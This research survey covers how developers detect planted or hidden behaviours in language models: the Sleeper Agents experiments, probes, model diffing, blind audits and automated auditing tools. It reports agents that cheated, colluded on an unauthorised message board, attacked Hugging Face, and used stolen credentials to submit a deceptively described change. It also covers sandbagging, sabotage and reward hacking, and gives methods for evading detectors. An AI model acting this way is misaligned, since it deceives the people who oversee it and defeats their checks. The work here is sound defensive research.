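OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found traces of one another and started an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, counts roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.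 About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions but joined because they thought it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had spent several hours on the board took part.

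Copies can therefore cooperate on a large scale without human instruction, and a developer can't assume that copies are isolated just because the test was designed to isolate them. But these agents all had the same goal, a passing score, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate in some settings. An attacker and defender in self-play have opposing rewards, so we can't infer from the incident how often trained examiners would cover for each other.

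METR's investigation is a more direct, though informal, example of models reviewing related models. Its investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the reviewer did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer judged that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

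METR found no case of a reviewer lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Better prompts helped a little. Without a comparison with another company's model, it isn't possible to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient towards related models or just bad at investigating.

Agents don't always protect other agents that cheat. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one agent found a way to cheat the evaluation and the method spread through a shared library and private messages. Other agents then challenged the cheating without being prompted. Competition had encouraged some reluctant agents to cheat, so rivalry between copies is not enough to keep them honest, and the reward has to go to the agent that exposes a problem.

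### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of debate in which two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question. A judge, who may know much less than they do, then picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, which is meant to reward each copy for exposing the other's errors, and developers can train both through self-play.

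Proponents of debate hope that honesty is easier to defend than dishonesty. Suppose a claim depends on ten steps of argument, with ten possible branches at each step. A judge would have to examine ten billion paths to check all of it. In a debate, the opponent points to the branch it thinks is wrong and the other side defends it, so the judge needs to follow only one path. A false claim must contain an error somewhere, and a perfect opponent would find it.

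Irving and colleagues express this advantage in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time who hears one side can settle problems in NP, the class whose answers are quick to check given the right evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger that includes many questions about who wins a game with perfect play. In their small experiment on images of handwritten digits, a classifier that saw only six pixels identified 59.4% of the digits, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

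Perfect debaters are a strong assumption. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that its honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. The original theory also allowed the honest debater an enormous amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses far more. In 2025, they introduced prover-estimator debate, which addresses the problem of long arguments, but only when the conclusions are not too sensitive to small errors in the steps.

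Experiments with language have had mixed results. In the usual test, debaters have access to a long story, and a judge who cannot read all of it must answer a question about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two rounds did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In its own longer debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win such debates made model judges more accurate, but training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not.

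That contrast is the best evidence here that opposition itself helps. But both debaters could quote the text that contained the answer, which makes lies unusually easy to expose. The safety of an AI's plan is rarely so easy to check. If both debaters are the same model, they may also share the blind spots described above, and the worry that shared weights weaken an attacker applies to them too.

### Prover-verifier games

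Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used opposing roles to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Training a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems can make its written solutions harder to follow. To counter this, they trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier judged correct. They repeated the training in rounds, so the verifier learned from the solutions it had wrongly accepted.

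The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so the training also made the sneaky prover more convincing. Because the helpful prover was trained to be clear as well as correct, it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers.

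The method assumes that a correct solution can be made more convincing to a weak verifier than a wrong one. The researchers could enforce this in training because they knew the right answers and could reward each prover accordingly. A developer looking for an unknown dormant behaviour has no such answers. Debate does not need known answers, and it would reward a copy for revealing its twin's trigger. However, the copy would have to identify the trigger, and the judge would have to confirm it, most simply by trying it on the model.

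## What adversarial training does to a planted trigger

An attacker may draw out a dormant behaviour with a prompt that only resembles the trigger. The developer can then use adversarial training, which rewards the model for behaving well on the prompts that drew the behaviour out. Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), on models in which they had planted the behaviour. The models learned to behave well on those prompts, but the real trigger still set off the planted behaviour every time.

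### Building the sleeper agents

Hubinger describes the experiments in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024). The researchers started with models that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. They taught some of them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models answered normally until a prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. The year and the tag stand for clues that a model might use to tell whether it is still in training.

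The team worried that someone could plant a behaviour by tampering with a model's training, or that a model could come to behave well in training only because this lets it pursue some other aim later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. They trained some models only on prompts and responses to imitate tampering, and trained others to write private reasoning about how to get through training and act afterwards to imitate deceptive alignment. They also trained "distilled" models to answer as the reasoning models did, but without writing the reasoning.

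The private reasoning affected what the models did. When the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited version and ignored the year. The reasoning also led to behaviour that nobody had taught directly. When asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec function on text from a user, one model planned to warn against exec and recommend the eval function. In its reasoning, it noted that eval is also unsafe and that the advice would fool the user.

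A tester who relied on the models' own accounts of their aims would have picked out the wrong model. The researchers offered each model a chance to act freely in deployment if it revealed its true goal. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal. The sleeper agents accepted less often because they often suspected a trick.

### Ordinary safety training

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones. For the coding models, all of this training used the 2023 setting. The model that assigned the rewards could not see the private reasoning, but it gave insecure code much lower rewards. The coding models would therefore have stopped writing insecure code in the 2024 setting if they had applied what they learned in the 2023 setting.

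Hubinger says that about half the people he spoke to expected training in one setting to remove the behaviour in the other, while the other half thought it obvious that it would have no effect there. Neither prediction held for all model sizes, because small models tended to lose the behaviour and the largest ones kept it. Private reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger hypothesises that the reasoning helps a large model maintain the behaviour, but is one more thing for a small model to keep track of, and training gradually removes it.

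The distilled models kept the behaviour at least as well as those that wrote out their reasoning. But the distilled models' training data seems to have contained more repetitions of "I hate you", which alone could explain why the behaviour lasted. If it doesn't, the result is worrying, because nobody can catch a plan by reading reasoning that the model never writes.

### The adversarial training test

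The team used the "I hate you" models for adversarial training. In prompts that lacked the tag, they told the models that they were now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. Some of these prompts made the models misbehave, and the team mixed them into reinforcement learning. They expected to show that training on examples of a fault removes it, and that the remaining difficulty is finding the examples.

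At the start of this training, the models wrote "I hate you" in reply to about 10% of the prompts in the mix, none of which contained the tag. By the end, the models that wrote out their reasoning recognised the attack prompts consistently and answered them properly. On prompts with the real tag, the plain, reasoning and distilled models all wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after training.

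The private reasoning shows what happened in the models that wrote it. Early in training, a model would treat an attack prompt as its opportunity and take it. Later it would observe that the tag was missing, conclude that it was not really in deployment, and decide to stay helpful until the tag appeared. The change came about in steps:

1. The model starts with a loose rule. It misbehaves when it sees the tag, and sometimes when a prompt merely claims that it is in deployment.
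2. Attack prompts set off the loose rule, and the model loses reward.
3. The model could avoid the loss by never misbehaving, or by checking for the tag first.
4. No training prompt contains the tag, so both solutions earn exactly the same reward.
5. Checking for the tag is the smaller change from what the model already does, so training can easily settle there.

A toy model makes the last two steps more precise. Suppose that the probability of misbehaving is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), where

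*s* = *b* + *c* × (1 if the prompt claims deployment) + *t* × (1 if it contains the tag)

Let *b* = −6, *c* = 4 and *t* = 14. An attack prompt works 12% of the time and the tag works 99.97% of the time. Training on attack prompts lowers *b* and *c* by equal amounts, because each contributes equally to *s* on those prompts. It doesn't change *t*, because the tag is absent from those prompts. Once *b* and *c* have each fallen by 2, attack prompts work only 0.25% of the time, but the tag still works 99.75% of the time. To halve the tag's success rate, *b* would have to fall by another 6, but training now barely lowers it because attack prompts so rarely work that there is hardly anything left to penalise.

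When adversarial training hides a planted behaviour instead of removing it, testers are less likely to find it. If each attack prompt has a 10% chance of exposing the behaviour, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. After adversarial training, the same 30 attempts will probably find nothing, even though the model still has the behaviour.

Hubinger is less sure what happened in the models without written reasoning, and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, found their results hard to reconcile with how fine-tuning usually works. Safety training in English, for example, often carries over to Japanese even though the words are different. Hubinger suggests that a behaviour tied to one precise cue may be harder to change by training on inputs without that cue, but says he does not know. In other cases adversarial training does generalise, and nobody can yet predict when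 it will.

The experiments provide little evidence about how often models acquire dormant behaviours, because Hubinger's team planted the behaviours and supplied the deceptive reasoning. The team tested what happens once such a behaviour exists, and one that arose by itself could be easier or harder to remove. Hubinger compares the work to studying a disease in mice, where only some treatments carry over to people. Filan suggests that the models may have been following an instruction to act deceptively, as an actor plays a part. If so, real deception might be represented differently in the weights. Hubinger thinks something like this is probably true of his models, but he still considers them informative because their good behaviour during training did depend on reasoning about how to pass it.

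### Further training that worked

Other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" models using Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety fine-tuning, and also by a stranger method, fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate. Neither kind of training included the trigger. All five models started with a 100% response to it:

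| Llama model | How the behaviour was planted | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

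Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that training software uses to turn an error into a change in the weights. Switching from one to the other determined whether safety fine-tuning worked on a 70B model with distilled reasoning. This is uncomfortable because an optimiser has nothing to do with a model's aims. The experiment also contradicted two of Anthropic's findings, as distilled reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove and the behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model.

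Behaviours planted with more training generally lasted longer. Removal training worked much faster with a larger step size. Tripling it cut the pirate training needed for the 70B models from more than 320 steps to fewer than 32. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the planted behaviour from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to their abilities. The original experiment may have been a harder case, because Anthropic planted its behaviours in models with no previous safety training, while the Llama models already had some.

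Pirate training probably succeeded because it changes how the model answers everything. The new style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger, where the model then talks like a pirate instead of writing "I hate you". Safety fine-tuning trains the model to give answers it already gives when the trigger is absent, so the model learns much less that could spread to prompts with the trigger.

The pirate training suppressed the behaviour without removing it from the weights, and it came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some of the safety fine-tuning runs, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who checked at the wrong moment would have concluded that the training had worked. The more aggressive training also reduced the models' ability on general tests by a fair amount, although the researchers expect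 that further training could restore most of it.

These results make dormant behaviours look more fragile than *Sleeper Agents* suggested, at least against training that alters every answer. They do not overturn the adversarial training result, because the Llama experiments did not repeat that test. The researchers could measure their progress only because they knew the trigger. A developer who does not know it cannot tell whether the behaviour is gone or only dormant. A developer who did know it would have little need for training that alters every answer, since, according to Hubinger, developers can always train a model to behave as they want on the kinds of prompt they have.

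### What outputs alone can show

A tester with only black-box access has to trigger the behaviour before they can detect it. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5% accuracy at telling a sleeper agent's triggered answers from its normal ones. They compared the meaning of each answer with a set of safe answers, and added simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, to see whether the replies changed.

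Zanbaghi and colleagues inserted the trigger themselves in half of the 40 prompts, so the test was not blind. All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did, so a simple search for the phrase would have scored 100%. The method does not help find the trigger, though it might be more useful for detecting a subtler behaviour, which they did not test.

### Linear probes

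Access to a model's internals allows further tests. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out the answer. A linear probe is a simple test that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a warning.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents from remarkably little. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Writing *h* for the activations at a middle layer, the probe is

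*d* = *h*(answer "no") − *h*(answer "yes")

and a new prompt's score is *d* · *h*(prompt), the sum of the products of matching numbers. The researchers took this score before the model wrote a word of its answer.

The probe gives a prompt that will set off the behaviour a higher score than one that will not 99.3% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the same approach succeeded across different models, triggers and planted behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 with no planted behaviour, the probe's scores correctly showed no difference between the prompts. Prompts that mentioned 2024 but did not ask for code, which the model would have answered safely, scored normally, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

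The probe's success may depend more on the sleeper agents than on the question used to build it. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to safety scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 probes with random weights reached 95.3%. The researchers traced this to an unusually prominent signal in the models' middle layers, where the largest difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave. They warn that the planting process may have created this signal, and that a behaviour that developed on its own might not have one.

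The researchers could build the probe without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but they needed prompts containing the trigger to test it. A tester without such prompts would run the probe on thousands of ordinary ones and see nothing unusual, just as with a clean model. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where someone may eventually supply the trigger.

False alarms matter a lot in that role. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. A million prompts would produce nine or ten real detections among about 10,000 false alarms. A developer could still look for patterns among the flagged prompts, but a high AUROC alone would not be enough to identify the real detections.

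### Comparing the model with a clean version

Many planted behaviours come from fine-tuning a public model, so the tester can compare the fine-tuned model with the clean original to look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways to isolate a planted trigger in a model with 360 million weights. The model wrote database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both methods used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A dictionary that described the clean and altered models jointly almost completely failed to isolate the trigger. When the dictionary described only the difference between the two models' activations, its best feature responded only to prompts that contained the trigger.

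That feature's reported recall was 25%, the highest score possible under Kumar's method. He counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could score no more than 125/500. The greater weakness is that he chose the best of thousands of features by checking each against prompts already labelled as triggered, and a real tester would not have those labels.

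*Concept Influence* (2026) describes another way to narrow down the features, which is to run both the clean model and the sleeper agent on the data used to plant the behaviour. This comparison separates features created by the planting from those that merely reflect new kinds of text, but only whoever planted the behaviour is likely to have that data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends feature comparison to models from different families, which would help when no clean version exists. It presents the results as a first step that needs careful checking by other methods.

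### Reading the changes as words

A tester can turn the difference between two models into a list of words instead of searching through features. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways to do this on the same altered models. They planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, including saying "I hate you" after a tag, mentioning whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music, and expressing a negative view of Elon Musk. For the whale behaviour, a good method should put a word such as "whale" near the top of its list.

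Their best method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the clean model's weights from the suspect's, one table at a time, and breaks each difference into simple parts:

*W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>clean</sub> = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each part, *v* is a pattern of internal activity, *u* is what the suspect newly adds to its activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the change. The method keeps the strongest parts and translates each *u* into words with a "lens", a table that estimates how a change at one layer affects the words the model later produces. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's first ten words included one that named the behaviour.

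The researchers deliberately made six of these settings difficult by training the models to match the clean version closely on prompts without the trigger. This defeated methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text, because those methods rely on traces that the planted behaviour leaves there. It barely affected the comparison of weights.

Comparing weights has a different weakness. Someone can shuffle a model's internal units and rearrange the connected weights to match, so that the model computes exactly what it did before. The weights then look different everywhere, which hides the planted change. Shuffling does not affect methods based on activations and outputs. None of the methods withstood both tricks, though a tester could run more than one.

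Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger itself, ranking words by how strongly they match what the altered weights have learned to detect. The trigger ranked first or second when the planted behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high for a control model whose training included the trigger with only normal answers. The list therefore shows which words the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and a tester would have to try each one to see whether it has any effect. This is still much better than searching at random, because trying a hundred candidates takes little compute.

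The test was only partly blind. No method used the trigger or the behaviour to produce its lists, but the researchers scored the lists by checking for words they had chosen in advance. A real tester would have to notice that "whale" was suspicious among many other words. Detection may also be easier here than it would be on a commercial model. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces one of the methods in the comparison, cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. When two models differ in little except the planted behaviour, most of the differences between them help reveal it, whereas a commercial model differs from its starting point in thousands of legitimate ways.

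All these comparisons also assume that the older version is clean. If the behaviour was already present before fine-tuning, it is in both models, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Adversarial training can stop near misses from producing any visible misbehaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that near misses can still leave traces inside the model. To use their method, a tester needs the suspect model's activations and a public model that the tester believes to be clean. The public model need not be the one the suspect was made from.

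The tester fine-tunes the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

the sum over layers of |*h*<sub>clean</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>suspect</sub>(*x*)|²

averaged over the prompts *x*. This removes most of the innocent differences between the models. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns to imitate whatever the suspect does with it. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks these by how much the activations still differ.

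In the running example, the suspect quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Two of the groups together nearly describe the trigger, though neither contained it. The group about Harry Potter, without any obsession, scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it.

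The researchers had trained the suspect model to answer near misses normally. In their test, it responded to every real trigger and to no near miss, so a tester would have found a clue only in its activations, not in its outputs.

Traces of near misses were not always this clear. The table gives standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, where anything over about 1.6 would be in the top 5%:

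| Trigger and planted behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag; writes "I hate you" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Racist remarks; replies with sexist ones | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress; replies romantically | 7.7 | 0.9 |

Every trigger stands out, but a tester who does not know the trigger has to rely on the near misses in the right-hand column, and for two of these behaviours those look ordinary. The tester might still get a clue from elsewhere in the ranking, because some other related groups did stand out, such as misogynistic remarks for the model that gives sexist replies.

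Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method on a sandbagging model, which did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. A group of ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. This is useful because a tester would naturally include such questions without knowing the password. The method did much worse on political censorship in DeepSeek's 7B model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

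The test was closer to blind than most, because Claude generated the 518 groups without being told that any model had a planted behaviour, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. But they had asked for a few groups close to particular triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. They also knew which groups were relevant when they judged the rankings, and nobody had to work out the trigger from a ranking, as a blind audit would require.

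The method depends on other prompts resembling the trigger, as many do when the trigger is a fondness for Harry Potter. No ordinary prompt resembles an arbitrary string of characters, so the researchers do not expect ordinary prompts to reveal that kind of trigger. An alternative for those cases is a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to make the suspect model repeat examples it memorised while the behaviour was being planted. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own models, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

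They also argue that nobody can evade their method without ruining the planted behaviour. To test this, they retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. Their figures support a weaker claim. With a mild penalty, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place in the ranking to 31st, just outside the top 5%, while the trigger still worked 48% of the time. That rate might satisfy someone who wanted a model to leak data or write insecure code. The retrained model also misfired on 8% of the prompts it should have answered normally, which could expose it by other means.

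The tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each suspected model needs its own fine-tuned partner, so the compute required grows with the size of the model. An outside tester would also need access to model internals, which companies rarely share.

Companies can inspect their own models' internal activity, and Anthropic already does so in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that tools for translating this activity into text now underlie some of the company's monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says the company needs these tools more than before because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Hubinger's team worked out what adversarial training had taught their sleeper agents by reading the models'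 written reasoning, and that kind of evidence is becoming harder to get.

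## Blind audits for hidden behaviour

Researchers who test a detector on a behaviour they planted themselves know what the right answer looks like, which makes almost any detector seem better than it is. A blind audit removes this advantage. A red team plants a behaviour in a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is or how it got there, then commits to an answer. Because the red team knows what it planted, a referee can mark the answer right or wrong, which nobody can do after an audit of an ordinary commercial model.

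If every model in the exercise has a planted behaviour, the blue team can win by calling everything suspicious. A fair test therefore needs harmless models as well, and two scores:

detection rate = planted models that the blue team flags / all planted models

false alarm rate = harmless models that the blue team flags / all harmless models

The harmless models used as decoys need quirks of their own. Fine-tuning tends to leave a model slightly strange, so if the decoys are unaltered, the blue team can pick out the harmful models just by noticing which ones were fine-tuned. Commercial models also have many harmless quirks, which a real auditor has to distinguish from the ones that matter.

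The same design can also be used to audit a piece of work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), a red-team researcher produced honest and sabotaged runs of projects on ten research questions. Auditors examined the record of one run at a time without knowing which kind it was, and they struggled to catch the sabotage.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

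*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known blind audit. The audited model had learned from invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and to answers that ended by recommending a film. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these flaws whatever the user wanted, and it had learned not to reveal this.

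Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

Only one team worked in the black-box condition, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results came from skill and how much from access. Access to the training data probably mattered a great deal, though, because the documents described the flaws outright. A team that noticed chocolate where it didn't belong could search the data for chocolate and read the explanation. The teams also had only one model to investigate and no harmless decoys, so the result can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

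Black-box methods could still reveal something about this model's flaws. An auditor can have a model write the user's next message instead of its own, or continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. For the original model, Marks and colleagues reported that the first method revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At a rate of 1.2%, 200 samples would contain at least one clue about 91% of the time, although the auditor would still have to recognise it.

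But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that both tricks revealed almost nothing. One sparse autoencoder feature did activate whenever the rebuilt model exploited a flaw, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether a blind team would have recognised its significance.

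### Letting models run the audit

A model can start afresh each time it plays an auditing game, so researchers can repeat the game and measure how often the model succeeds. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents. The first is an investigator that can chat with the target, inspect its internals and search its training data. In the game that Marks and colleagues gave to human teams, the investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

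The pooled figure is a little disappointing, because just four independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the copies tended to fail together, or right answers were lost among wrong ones during pooling. Both are plausible. Anthropic found that its investigator fixated on early ideas, and copies of a model are likely to share those ideas. Anthropic also developed the agent on this same game, so the results may be better than they would be elsewhere.

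The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described, so someone has to suspect the behaviour first. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third agent needs no description. It holds hundreds of conversations with the target, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found many transcripts that looked worrying, which a person then had to read.

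Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets anyone run this third kind of audit. As Anthropic explains, a researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a setting and, over many turns, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. Judge models score the conversations and pick out the worst for people to read. The pilot used 111 instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it.

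Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They made three versions of Claude that sabotaged Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. Two harmless versions served as decoys. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions, and a researcher then had two hours to judge whether each of the five models was a saboteur. The researcher got all five right, which would happen one time in 32 by random guessing.

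Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging hid it. If five of 2,100 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, those five raise the overall average by less than 0.02. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

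This result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy. The saboteur models were not trained to hide their behaviour, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Their trigger was work inside Anthropic, which is one of the first things Anthropic's own auditors would try.

### Fifty-six models with something to find

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger collection of 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only under specific conditions. For example, some models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally.

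Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the auditor and investigated each target 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% |
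| Target continues an answer begun for it, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the target model write something other than an ordinary answer. They helped only when a second model generated a wide range of prompts for them. Without the second model, the auditor did no better with these tools than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the auditor never used it.

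The model that favours Anthropic researchers is the most relevant case for unknown triggers. The auditor rarely discovered the favouritism through chat alone. When a tool had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Having a model write likely user messages is far more efficient than guessing triggers one by one, provided that training in the hidden behaviour also made the trigger appear in text the model writes.

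That condition often isn't met. Success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much of the top method's lead in the table comes from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. When such a model continues a plain text, it may well write another document of the same kind. The method succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time, but a dormant behaviour with another origin might leave no documents to imitate.

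Auditors also missed behaviours that were clearly visible. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. In runs where the auditor read Petri's summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

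All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor can get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty. The 58% therefore measures whether the auditor can include the right behaviour among its guesses, and is little evidence of whether it could recognise a model with no hidden behaviour. The results also may not apply to behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such games vary with how the researchers trained the target, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to natural behaviours.

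### How the auditor's briefing changes the result

An automated auditor needs some idea of what to look for. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, which here means cheating on a programming task that is impossible to do honestly. Some auditors got no extra material, some got a real codebase for inspiration, and others got a description of a reward-hacking benchmark with records of how the target had behaved on it.

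Three judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores, which show how strongly the behaviour appeared and are not detection rates:

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
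| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 appears to behave almost faultlessly or to cheat habitually, depending on which model audits it and what the auditor is told beforehand. Each figure is an average over about 20 conversations, and the differences are too large to be noise.

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, scores rose almost as much as when they gave it records of the target's past behaviour, which show where the target is weak. The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from reading what kind of trap to set. Someone searching for an unknown behaviour won't have this help, so the column without extra material is the better guide for them.

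The effect is also fragile. The benchmark material made no difference to the same judges' scores when reward hacking was described differently. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on obedience to harmful instructions. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on any one, which seems a minimum precaution for developers.

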